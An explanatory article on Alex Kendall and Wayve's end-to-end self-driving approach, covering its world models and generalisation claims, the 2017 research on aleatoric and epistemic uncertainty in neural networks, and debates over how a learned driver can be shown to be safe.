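# Alex Kendall on embodied AI, uncertainty and self-driving safety

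## Alex Kendall, Wayve and the idea of a car that learns to drive

Alex Kendall is an AI researcher and engineer from New Zealand who runs Wayve, a London company that develops software for self-driving cars. He co-founded it in 2017, at the end of a doctorate at the University of Cambridge. He is known for his research with Yarin Gal on how a neural network can estimate its own uncertainty, and for his long campaign to build self-driving cars around a single network that learns to drive from data. Wayve calls this approach AV2.0. It is one form of embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a car or robot.

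Kendall did his doctorate under Roberto Cipolla in Cambridge's Machine Intelligence Laboratory, according to the University of Cambridge's *An audience with Alex Kendall*. Much of the work was on perception, which meant working out from images where a camera is and what surrounds it. In Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 6*, a 2025 podcast hosted by the head of the chip designer Arm, a Wayve partner, he recalled an internship at the drone maker Skydio, where he wrote the company's first deep learning system. With it, a drone that had followed people in blue t-shirts could follow people in general. After he returned to Cambridge, larger companies offered to buy his technology, some of them for perception or for labelling data. He thought these uses were too limited, because he saw making decisions as the point of a vision system. Deep learning had taken over one perception task after another, and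 he expected it to take over control of the vehicle too.

Kendall co-founded Wayve with Amar Shah, another Cambridge machine-learning researcher, and started out as its technology chief. According to *Wayve*, by the pseudonymous kvynlim, Shah left in 2020, when Kendall became sole chief executive. Investors valued the company at $8.6 billion in February 2026. When Kendall argues for learned driving, he is also arguing for the product he sells.

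### Two ways past a parked van

Suppose a delivery van has double-parked on a narrow street with its hazard lights on.

In a modular system, engineers divide driving into parts and design the interfaces between them. Perception software finds the van in the sensor data and outputs a box labelled as a vehicle, with its length and a speed of zero. Localisation software places the car on a high-definition map, a detailed survey of lanes, kerbs and signals. Prediction software estimates whether the box is about to move. Planning software must then determine whether the van is parked or queuing, because in a queue the car should wait. An engineer has written a test for this, perhaps combining time at standstill with the state of the next traffic light, and another rule for when the car may cross the centre line. Control software turns the chosen path into steering and speed. If the car never pulls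 out, engineers can check each part in turn for the failure. However, any information an interface leaves out is lost to the parts that follow. A planner that receives a box at zero speed has no information about the van's open rear doors or the driver walking off with a parcel.

In end-to-end learning, a single neural network takes in camera images and outputs a short path for the car. No engineer defines "parked". Training uses many recordings of drivers passing stationary vehicles and waiting in queues, and adjusts the network's weights until its output resembles what those drivers did. The open doors and the parcel can affect the path if they helped to predict the drivers' choices. When the car gets it wrong, engineers have no rule to correct, so they usually add more examples of that kind or change the training.

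Few companies now sit at either extreme. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025, Kendall conceded that anyone competent uses deep learning somewhere. He said the older approach persists in hand-designed interfaces, a dependence on detailed maps and perhaps a lot of hardware. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reported that Tesla moved to an end-to-end model a few years ago and that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combines one with rules and maps.

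Kendall's main argument for a fully learned driving system is that every drive turns up something new, so no collection of rules or examples will cover everything. The system therefore has to generalise, which means performing well in situations that were not in its training data. His example, from the day of the Sequoia interview, was a road worker who was rolling out a carpet at a pedestrian crossing but did not want to cross. The car had to work out whether it could pass without yielding, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing a rule for that situation in advance.

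A company that depends on maps has to survey each city before it can operate there and keep the survey current. Wayve licenses its software to manufacturers whose cars carry different sensors, some with cameras alone and some with radar and lidar (a laser scanner), and Kendall puts more than 99 per cent of the cost and effort into a base model common to all of them. Siddartha Khastgir, professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Claims Journal that end-to-end models should indeed be quicker to develop and deploy, but he would not call either technology safer than the other.

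### From 250 metres to generated video

The earliest evidence is modest and now mostly of historical interest. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a Renault Twizy, a small electric car, to follow a lane by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. The system used images from one forward camera, the car's speed and its steering angle to choose a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward was in effect the distance the car covered without help.

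Their algorithm trains two networks together. The actor, π, picks an action *a* in a state *s*. The critic, Q, estimates how much reward will follow, and training pushes it towards the relation

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ₊₁ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁))

Here *r* is the immediate reward and γ, which they set at 0.9, discounts later rewards. The second term is zero when an episode ends. A takeover by the safety driver ends the episode and removes all future reward, so the critic learns to assign a lower value to the steering that led to the takeover.

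The team tuned the settings in a simulator, then trained the network in the car on 250 metres of private road. A policy of driving straight ahead at constant speed needed 11 takeovers over that distance, and random steering needed 34. After 35 training episodes, which took 37 minutes, the network working from raw pixels needed one takeover. A version that first compressed each image into a short numerical summary needed none after 11 episodes and 15 minutes. Compression had made little difference in the simulator, which suggests the visual clutter of a real road was a large part of the difficulty.

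The car was tested on the same road it was trained on. Episodes ended if it went above 10 km/h, and the team discarded runs that other road users interrupted. The experiment therefore showed that a real car could learn a simple skill from almost no instruction, but did not test whether it could generalise. Kendall and colleagues also pointed out that as the car improves, takeovers become rarer, so the reward gives it less to learn from.

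Wayve's next demonstration that year used a world model, a network that learns to predict how a scene will change, including in response to the car's own actions. According to Packt Hub, one network compressed the camera images, and a second learned to predict the next compressed state from the current one and the car's action. Wayve then trained a driving policy on those predictions, without moving the car. The training recordings came from sunny days in Cambridge, but the policy also drove in rain. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that the model had 100,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) and simulated an image of 30 by 3 pixels.

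A year later the company had turned to imitation. Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes a network that learned from 30 hours of human driving and then drove 35 km in traffic on two urban routes absent from its training data. Most driving is straight ahead or stationary, so a network that simply copies unsorted recordings tends to go straight at average speed, and the engineers had to rebalance the data to give other manoeuvres more weight. More data led to fewer interventions, though they wrote that performance was not yet near a human driver's. *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022), which Kendall and Cipolla co-authored, then combined imitation with a world model. In the CARLA driving simulator, the system beat the previous best driving score by 31 per cent in a town and weather new to it.

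GAIA, Wayve's later series of world models, generates realistic driving video. The Decoder reported that the first version grew from one billion to nine billion parameters during 2023. *GAIA-1 (2023)* presents footage in which the car pitches and rolls over speed bumps and other road users react to it. In some clips the car leaves the road, which went beyond the training data. *GAIA-2 (2025)* extended the generated video to a full ring of cameras, with scenes from Britain, the United States and Germany. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025 with 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, and about ten times as much training data, according to EVMagz. Wayve built GAIA-3 mainly for evaluation, and it can generate dangerous variations on a scene that nobody could safely stage on a road.

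Kendall regards world models as the way a car reasons. He credits them with making Wayve's cars creep forward at blind junctions until the view opens up, and slow down in fog. World models may explain this behaviour, but a network that had only copied careful human drivers might do the same. *World Models (2026)*, a survey of the technique, lists as an open question how far photorealistic video improves a vehicle's planning and how far it merely supplies extra training data. Kendall says that synthetic scenes recombine real recordings and do not replace them.

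LINGO, the other line of research, adds language. Kendall says he first told his team to drop the idea in 2021 because a start-up needs focus. LINGO-1 appeared in 2023 and LINGO-2, which Wayve demonstrated on public roads, followed in 2024, according to kvynlim's chronology. The model can drive, describe what it is doing and answer questions, such as what it finds risky. Kendall expects language to enrich the training, let passengers give instructions and help engineers or regulators find out why a car acted as it did. This last use is the least certain, because a fluent explanation may not match the computation that produced the manoeuvre. As of autumn 2025, the demonstrations ran on computers outside the car, and Kendall was waiting for the next generation of automotive chips to run the model inside it.

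### How well the driving transfers

The case for AV2.0 rests heavily on generalisation, and nearly all the figures for it come from Wayve.

When Wayve began driving in the United States in late 2024, it collected 500 hours of local data over eight weeks. James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports the company's statement that performance then approached the British level. Kendall says that hundreds of hours brought the system within 10 per cent of its best performance. Early results in Germany, the next country, were three times better than the first American ones. For a new type of vehicle, 100 hours of data improved performance eightfold, on a measure that Wayve did not define.

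In 2025 Wayve took a single model on a tour of more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan. It describes the driving as "zero-shot", meaning that it did no fine-tuning for a city before testing there. The model could still have trained on some footage from the city. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that 62 per cent of the first 90 cities were new to the test fleet, but only 14 per cent had contributed no data at all. In a funding announcement, Wayve (2026) counted 219 cities on the whole tour with no prior local data, 260 with less than 10 km of it and a further 81 with less than 100 km. Those add up to 560, so the 219 are presumably part of the 260. The 219 cities are the strictest test of the claim, and that is still a lot of cities. But safety drivers supervised the driving, and neither announcement includes the rate at which they took over. The tour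 is evidence of breadth, but without that rate it is hard to say how well the car drove.

Kendall's favourite example is Tokyo, where journalists rode in a Nissan running Wayve's software in September 2025, four months after the company first drove in the city or had access to the vehicle. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports the company's account that it began driving on the first day, doubled its internal performance metric after one month, and achieved consistent performance after three.

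Kendall is more specific than the press releases about what fails to transfer. He says safety-critical behaviour and smoothness are almost the same in every country, but navigation, road signs and local rules differ. For example, the network learned to turn right at a red light in America and had to learn not to in Germany.

### Why start with cars

Kendall has always presented cars as one stage of a larger project. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes a plan to license the technology to carmakers first and robot manufacturers later, and he expects embodied AI to spread into factories, healthcare and homes. He began with driving because the car industry already has a global supply chain, plenty of data, a business case and regulators working on self-driving, while other kinds of robot have little of this.

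The same reasoning leads him to expect robots that move around to arrive before robots that handle objects. A moving robot needs to plan a safe path to a destination from a view of its surroundings, and he describes Wayve's system as close to a general-purpose agent for that. Handling objects requires data that hardly anyone has collected, hardware that lacks a mature supply chain, and a sense of touch, which he calls "still a really hard challenge". He guesses that robotic manipulation is about where self-driving was in 2015.

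He also believes that learning to handle objects will in turn make a model better at driving. This is much more speculative. The state of supply chains explains why a company would start with cars, but it doesn't affect whether driving skill carries over to a robot arm.

### On the road in late 2026

Wayve has commercial agreements for both driver assistance and self-driving, a distinction its marketing sometimes blurs. With driver assistance, a human driver remains responsible and must supervise, even with hands off the wheel. A self-driving vehicle drives without human monitoring.

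The agreements with Nissan and Mercedes-Benz are for driver assistance. Nissan plans to put Wayve's software into its ProPILOT system, starting in Japan with the Elgrand van in the year to March 2028. Mercedes-Benz signed in September 2026 for assistance on city streets and motorways, in cars due within two years. Popa (2026, *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*) points out that Mercedes already sells a system, Drive Pilot, that lets the driver look away from the road. It works only on motorways, at up to 95 km/h, in the right-hand lane, behind another vehicle and above 4 degrees Celsius. Wayve's software will cover far more kinds of road, but drivers will have to keep watching the road while using it.

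Under its partnership with Uber, Wayve is to supply the self-driving software for robotaxis that Uber will own and operate in more than ten markets. In June 2026 the companies added vehicles from Stellantis, the maker of Jeep. Public rides began in London on 3 September 2026. Wayve (2026) said in its launch announcement that customers who book an ordinary Uber may be matched with one of its electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es, at no extra cost, for trips anywhere in the city except the airports. They can decline and take a conventional car. The companies call the rides autonomous but also supervised, and Lewis (2026), in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*, reported that drivers remain on board.

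## What a neural network does not know: the 2017 research on uncertainty

Before Kendall set out to show that a learned driver generalises, he studied cases where neural networks fail to generalise. An ordinary network that estimates distance from a photograph returns a number for every pixel, whether the pixel shows a lorry ten metres away or a patch of fog, but it doesn't indicate how wrong each number may be. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) added an estimate of likely error to each output and split that estimate by cause.

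Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the observation, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model. Many settings of a network's weights may fit the training data about equally well but disagree about a new image, and more relevant data narrows the choice between them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), an introduction to the subject, uses the example of a weather forecaster. If she is very sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, her uncertainty about whether it will rain is roughly aleatoric. If her best estimate is 20 per cent but she has so little data that she is unsure of that figure, her uncertainty about the figure is epistemic.

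Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often occur together on the road. Dense fog hides the car ahead, and more foggy photographs would not reveal it, so the uncertainty about that car is aleatoric. But a network trained only in sunshine also has epistemic uncertainty in fog, which foggy training data would reduce. A pedestrian 200 metres away may fill only a few pixels, too few to show which way she is facing. That uncertainty is also aleatoric, although a sharper camera would help. Kendall's slides for *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper he co-wrote, give better sensing as the remedy for aleatoric uncertainty and more data as the remedy for epistemic uncertainty. A kangaroo in clear daylight would cause almost purely epistemic uncertainty in a network trained only in Britain, because the image is sharp but the training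 data contained nothing like it.

### Learning the size of the error

For aleatoric uncertainty, Kendall and Gal gave the network a second output. Beside its prediction ŷ it produces *s*, the natural logarithm of the variance it expects around that prediction. Training then minimises this loss, averaged over pixels, where *y* is the true value:

loss = ½ · exp(−s) · (y − ŷ)² + ½ · s

If the network estimates that a car is 18 metres away when it is actually 20 metres away, the error is 2 metres. With s = 0 (a variance of 1), the loss is ½ × 1 × 4 + 0 = 2. With s = ln 4 (a variance of 4), the loss is ½ × ¼ × 4 + ½ × 1.39, or about 1.19. The loss is smaller with the larger variance because that variance fits the error better.

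If the loss had only its first term, the network could bring it close to zero for any error by outputting an enormous variance. The ½s term prevents this because it increases with the variance. At a variance of 100, the same error of 2 gives a loss of 0.02 + 2.30 = 2.32, which is higher than at a variance of 1. For any given error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, in this case 4. A high variance increases the loss when the prediction is good. For example, an error of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.13 at s = 0 but 0.72 at s = ln 4.

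The network learns *s* from its errors on the training images, so nobody has to label them with uncertainties. The factor exp(−s) also reduces the influence of pixels where the error is usually large, such as distant objects, reflections or bad labels. Kendall and Gal called this effect learned loss attenuation. Using the logarithm avoids division by zero and keeps the variance positive. In the experiments they used a version of the loss based on absolute error, which they found usually works better in vision.

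### Asking many slightly different networks

Epistemic uncertainty requires a different method, which compares the predictions of many plausible sets of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. It starts from a prior, which describes the weights considered plausible before training, and the data turns the prior into a posterior. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a large network, so Kendall and Gal used an approximation called Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, while the same image goes through the network many times. Each pass uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

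With *T* passes, the total variance is approximately

Var(y) ≈ [ (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σ ŷₜ)² ] + (1/T) Σ σ̂ₜ²

The part in square brackets is the epistemic uncertainty, the variance of the predictions across passes. The last term is the aleatoric uncertainty, the average of the variances that the network outputs. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) derives the same split from the law of total variance, a standard result in probability.

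If four passes put a car at 19, 20, 20 and 21 metres, each with an output variance of 1, the mean is 20 and the mean of the squares is 400.5, so the epistemic variance is 400.5 − 400 = 0.5. Adding the aleatoric variance of 1 gives a total of 1.5, or a standard deviation of about 1.2 metres. If the passes instead give 12, 18, 22 and 28 metres, the mean is still 20, so a planner that received only the mean would treat the two cars identically. But the epistemic variance is now 434 − 400 = 34 and the total is 35, a standard deviation of almost 6 metres.

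The epistemic term measures only how much the passes disagree. If the car is really at 30 metres and all four passes put it near 20, the term stays small.

### What the experiments found

Kendall and Gal tested the method on two tasks, estimating depth from one image and labelling each pixel by type of object. They trained networks on fractions of a dataset, and also tested them on a different kind of dataset. Make3D contains photographs with depths measured by laser, CamVid street scenes, and NYUv2 indoor scenes. The depth and labelling figures below use different scales, so they can be compared only within a task.

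| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | a quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth | half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Depth | all of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth | all of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Labelling | all of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Labelling | all of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The depth results fit the theory well. As the training data grew fourfold, epistemic variance fell by almost two-thirds and aleatoric variance hardly changed. Epistemic variance rose again on unfamiliar indoor scenes. But the network trained on a quarter of Make3D had more epistemic variance on familiar scenes (7.73) than the one trained on the full dataset had on unfamiliar scenes (4.87), so an alarm threshold set for one network may be useless for another.

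Kendall and Gal also wrote that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training set. Their labelling results contradict this, because aleatoric uncertainty more than doubles from CamVid to NYUv2. A reviewer asked about the increase, according to the reviews published by NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, but the paper still describes aleatoric uncertainty as approximately constant. Perhaps rooms are harder to label than streets, especially with categories made for roads. But the method gives no reason to expect aleatoric uncertainty to stay constant, because the variance is a learned output and training fixes its value only on images like those in the training set. Epistemic uncertainty rose almost ninefold in the same test, so it was still the better signal of unfamiliar data.

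The gains in accuracy were small. On CamVid, the score for overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 67.1 to 67.4 with aleatoric uncertainty, 67.2 with epistemic and 67.5 with both. On Make3D, modelling both cut the relative error from 0.167 to 0.149 but made the root-mean-square error slightly worse. Kendall and Gal took the CamVid result as a sign that large datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty. That conclusion is odd because CamVid has only 367 training images, although each contains many labelled pixels.

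Discarding the most uncertain pixels improved accuracy on the rest, as it should if the uncertainty estimates are useful. But the curves for the two kinds of uncertainty were very similar. Kendall and Gal suggested that when a network models only one kind, its estimate partly compensates for the missing kind. This was an early hint that the two would be hard to separate.

Speed was a bigger obstacle for cars. Their network took 150 milliseconds to process an image on a graphics card of the time, and the aleatoric output added almost no time. Running 50 dropout passes often made the network 50 times slower. At that rate, each image would take 7.5 seconds, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 100 metres. Some networks have dropout only in their last few layers and can repeat just those, but this one had it throughout. Kendall and Gal left real-time epistemic uncertainty to future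 research.

### From uncertain pixels to safer driving

McAllister and colleagues, who included both of Wayve's founders, explained what a car might do with such estimates. In their example, an oncoming car at a junction is about to turn across the self-driving car's path. The perception software detects the car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. In a modular system that passes on only its best guess, the prediction software receives "no indicator" and predicts that the car will go straight, so the planner drives on into a crash. If the perception software makes the same mistake but passes on probabilities, the prediction software can calculate the chance that the car will turn, and the planner can slow down.

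This requires every part of the system to accept probabilities as well as produce them. McAllister and colleagues knew of no research on prediction software that took uncertain input, and they warned that approximation errors could build up from one part to the next. Kendall adds in his slides that the models often underestimate their uncertainty. The junction example was also hypothetical, and nobody tested it in an experiment.

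In the same paper, McAllister and colleagues called for cars that passengers can question and direct. Interpretability means that a passenger could ask why the car moved left and learn that it was giving a cyclist more room, and that engineers could inspect intermediate outputs such as depth and predicted motion. Compliance means following the passenger's wishes, for example to slow down, within the limits of safety and the law. The researchers already favoured training the whole chain jointly while keeping the intermediate outputs available for inspection. A fully end-to-end network has no designed interfaces through which to pass probabilities, so how Wayve's cars handle unfamiliar situations is a separate question.

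Two years later, in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues including Gal tested the idea in the CARLA simulator, using a single Bayesian network to steer a car from camera images. They point out that an average prediction can be dangerous, because if half the sampled networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average steers straight into it. In one scenario, a stationary vehicle blocked the road 40 metres ahead, in conditions the network had not trained on. The estimated probability of staying safe was 0.00 without a safeguard, and 0.90, with a margin of 0.05, when the car slowed or braked whenever the sampled networks disagreed too much. In familiar conditions, the safeguard never stopped the car unnecessarily.

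That result is encouraging, but the team set the warning levels using earlier runs in which the uncertainty spiked as the car approached the same obstacle, which would be impossible with an obstacle nobody had anticipated. The result also came from a Bayesian approximation other than Monte Carlo dropout. In a separate roundabout test without the stopping rule, the dropout network drove perfectly in its training weather but failed badly in rain, which lowered its overall safety estimate from 0.87 to 0.58.

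### Could it have prevented the 2016 Tesla crash?

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing the highway. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. Kendall and Gal open their paper with the crash, which they attribute to perception software that confused the white side of the trailer with bright sky. They conclude that real-time Bayesian deep learning could have averted it. Kendall repeats the argument more cautiously in his 2017 essay *Deep Learning Is Not Good Enough, We Need Bayesian Deep Learning for Safe AI*, and quotes Tesla's statement that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer against the sky.

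None of the experiments tested whether uncertainty estimates could have prevented the crash. They used still images, with no Tesla software or data and no braking system. To prevent the crash, the network would have had to give high uncertainty for that trailer early enough, and the rest of the car would have had to respond by braking or alerting the driver, without also doing so at every bright patch of sky. Kendall and Gal acknowledged that the real-time tool did not yet exist. It is also unclear which kind of uncertainty mattered. White paint against a bright sky is a contrast problem, so the uncertainty was at least partly aleatoric, but a trailer seen side-on across a highway may also have been rare in the training data, which would make it partly epistemic.

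The investigations also describe a wider failure. In *Investigation PE 16-007*, the US road-safety regulator's report, Habib records that the automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver took no action. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, began its statement of probable cause with the lorry driver's failure to yield. According to CarAdvice's *Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash due to ‘over-reliance on automation, lack of safeguards’*, the NTSB found that Autopilot had worked as programmed, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise a lorry crossing from a side road. Fortune (2017) reported that the NTSB named Autopilot's operational design as a contributing factor because it let drivers go for long periods without steering or watching the road. An uncertainty estimate might have helped a system designed to act on it, but explaining the Florida crash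 by the lack of one leaves out most of what the investigators found.

### The dispute over Bayesian networks

In a blog post, machine-learning researchers Gelada and Buckman accept that epistemic uncertainty is valuable, but argue that a Bayesian neural network's estimate of it is only as good as the network's prior.

Their argument starts from the fact that large networks can fit almost anything, including deliberately wrong labels. So for any training set there is a network *f* that fits it and generalises well, and another network *g* that fits it equally well and gives wrong answers elsewhere. Bayes' rule multiplies each network's prior probability by how well it fits the data. Since both fit perfectly, the ratio between them after training is the same as before:

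P(f | data) / P(g | data) = P(f) / P(g)

If the prior treats the two as about equally likely, no amount of data that both fit will separate them, and the uncertainty about new inputs never shrinks. Researchers commonly use a simple bell curve over each weight as the prior. Gelada and Buckman doubt that this favours networks that generalise, though they admit they are speculating. They concede that Bayesian networks often produce reasonable estimates in practice, but suspect that this is due to the approximations and not to Bayes' rule. They also note that simple ensembles (several networks trained separately) tend to do better.

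In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), Andrew Gordon Wilson replies that the prior that matters is the one over functions, meaning the input-output behaviour the weights produce, not the one over the weights themselves. A vague prior over an image network's weights still strongly favours some functions because the architecture is built for images, and ordinary training relies on that same structure to generalise. Wilson considers averaging over many plausible models, instead of relying on one, the essence of the Bayesian approach. On this view, an ensemble is an approximate Bayesian method, so its success supports his position.

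Wilson is persuasive about ensembles and about the danger of ignoring epistemic uncertainty altogether, which tends to make networks overconfident. But he shows only that the prior over functions has structure. A safety engineer needs to know whether that structure is right for rare events on the road, so Gelada and Buckman's demand for evidence stands. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) still lists the choice of prior as one of the complications of the Bayesian approach.

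### Can anyone separate the two, and fast enough?

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) question the split itself. They argue that researchers use the two terms for too many different quantities, and Kendall and Gal are a main example. A network's current estimate of the noise is not the same as the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data. If the few foggy examples in a training set happen to have consistent labels, the network may output a low variance for fog that is actually very ambiguous. Bickford Smith and colleagues also call Kendall and Gal's claim about aleatoric uncertainty on unfamiliar data misleading.

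Their alternative starts from the decision. They define uncertainty as the loss to expect from the best available action, and ask how much particular new data would reduce it. For a car, doubt about whether an object in the lane is a bag or a dog would then matter far more than doubt about whether a building is 80 or 90 metres away. They add that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable guide to whether anyone should trust the model, and that judging this requires outside testing.

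In experiments, separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty works only partly. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) compared 19 combinations of methods on medical images. The type of uncertainty that theory recommends for a task usually did best, but the two estimates still influenced each other. Ensembles of five networks performed best overall. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues also discuss "epistemic collapse", in which the members of an ensemble agree more as the networks grow, so the epistemic estimate fades. This would be a problem for a company that plans to train ever larger models.

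In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took real inputs from 13 datasets and generated the outcomes with known noise, so they could check uncertainty estimates against the true values. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation with the true value ran from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric. Some overlap between the two estimates was genuine, since noisy data also leaves more models plausible, but many methods' estimates overlapped more than they should. Most methods also tracked disagreement between models better than actual risk, the same weakness as in the four passes that agree on the wrong distance. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) substantially reduces the correlation between the two uncertainties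 on five benchmarks by giving each its own parameters and training target.

The speed problem looks easier to solve than it did in 2017. Michelmore and colleagues restricted the randomness to the final layers, and *HybridFlow* (2025) estimates both uncertainties with a single model. One of the two best methods in Wizgall and colleagues' comparison also estimates epistemic uncertainty from one network, by measuring how far an input is from the training data. That measurement fails if the network gives a kangaroo the same internal features as a pedestrian, so the method constrains the layers to keep different inputs apart. However, Wizgall and colleagues tested it on tables of numbers, not on video from a moving car.

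They also trained each method on white wines and used its epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the single-network method scored 0.98 and Monte Carlo dropout 0.94. But red wines are chemically very different from white ones. When Wizgall and colleagues kept only wines equally distant from the training data, which differed mainly in how their properties combined, the scores fell to 0.55 and 0.53, and the best ensemble reached only 0.67. Kendall's road worker unrolling a carpet at a crossing is a similar case, because it combines familiar things in a way that no training set contains.

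## Can a learned driver be shown to be safe?

Kendall argues that a learned driver can be safe, partly because he thinks learning generalises better than written rules. He accepts that more training data will not remove every error, so a developer must also design the system for safety and support it with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. He sees no need to trace each decision to a line of code, since there are other ways to understand a network. He also thinks that a car using cameras can match a human driver, and that adding radar and lidar can improve on that. He made these points to Sequoia Capital, whose hosts did not press him on them, and had defended some of them in Parliament three years earlier.

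### Detecting the unfamiliar

In October 2022 Kendall gave MPs two examples of a Wayve car handling unfamiliar situations, according to the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022). After a storm, the car came up to a fallen tree, indicated, drove round it on the other side of the road and pulled back in. Near Highbury Corner in London, a bus driver put an arm out and waved, and the car slowed to let the bus out. When an MP asked whether the car could tell that wave from an invitation to overtake, Kendall said it could.

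The bus is the weaker example, because a car that slows when a bus starts to edge out would have done the same. Wayve would have to rerun the scene without the arm to find out whether it mattered. Kendall also chose both examples, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel of every Wayve car at the time.

A safety argument depends more on what happens when generalisation fails. Paul Newman, an Oxford engineering professor who founded the self-driving software company Oxbotica, gave evidence beside Kendall and told the MPs that a car must detect when it is "not fine" and then carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. Kendall similarly said that if the map is wrong or the connection drops, the car should either drive on or detect that it can't and pull over. A dropped connection is easy to detect, but an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data, may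 produce a high-confidence error without any warning.

In 2017 Kendall's answer was an explicit estimate of epistemic uncertainty. He now describes the caution that Wayve's cars show in fog and at blind junctions as emergent, meaning that it comes from training and no engineer specified it. He did not tell Sequoia Capital whether the cars also calculate an explicit uncertainty estimate.

Emergent caution doesn't need dozens of passes through the network for each image, which was the problem that held back the 2017 method. It can also be proportionate, with the car slowing a little in mist and a lot in fog. But it is harder to check. An engineer can compare an uncertainty estimate with the network's errors, set a threshold, and log the value for a crash investigator. Emergent caution shows up only in the driving, so engineers have to test whether the car slows down in many difficult scenes,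 and they can't test scenes nobody has thought of.

Any large set of driving recordings contains many blind corners and drivers who crept round them, so a network can learn that the view beyond is uncertain. In the terms of the 2017 research, this is mostly aleatoric uncertainty. A kangaroo on a British road would be a case of epistemic uncertainty, and good behaviour at corners is little evidence that a car would handle it well. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice-president of AI, says in Claims Journal that human drivers stay safe because they become conservative when they do not know what comes next. His explanation only covers drivers who notice that they do not know.

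Kendall says Wayve's engineers use unsupervised learning, which needs no human labels, to group recordings and pick out the unusual ones. They also look for recordings where the system drives badly, and concentrate the training on both kinds of recording. This should improve the next version of the network, but it doesn't help a car while it is in an unfamiliar scene.

### Adding rules to a learned driver

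One response to confident mistakes is to let the network drive but set limits it cannot override. Kendall says many people in the industry now ask for end-to-end AI with "hard constraints" or safety guarantees. He objects that joining a rule-based system to a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds", or just adds cost and complexity. Badrinarayanan similarly argues that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in situations its designers did not foresee.

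The fallen tree illustrates their point. If a checking program forbids any path that crosses a solid centre line, it will block the network's path round the tree, and the car will stay where it is. Engineers then add an exception for obstructions, and another for obstructions near a bend, and soon they are writing the list of rules that end-to-end learning was supposed to replace.

Some limits are not like that. Take the rule that a car must be able to stop within the distance it can see to be clear. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

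d = v·t + v² / 2a

A car travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres per second) needs about 22 metres to stop, assuming a half-second reaction time and braking of 6 metres per second squared. If only 15 metres of clear road are visible before a corner, the checker would limit the car to about 24 miles an hour, whatever is round the corner. Because the rule doesn't rely on a list of situations, it also applies to new ones. But it does rely on an accurate measurement of the clear distance, and perception software that mistakes a trailer for sky will report a clear road. A checker is therefore most useful when its perception is separate from the driver's.

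Waymo defends a similar checking layer. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai agrees with Kendall in dismissing the old collections of specialised modules as unmaintainable and preferring a few large models that learn from data what is relevant. But Thirumalai argues that a network going straight from pixels to steering risks failures that are hard to understand. Waymo has therefore added a separate AI system that checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Thirumalai calls this layer non-negotiable for expanding a driverless service safely. Waymo told Reuters, in the report carried by Claims Journal, that "end-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

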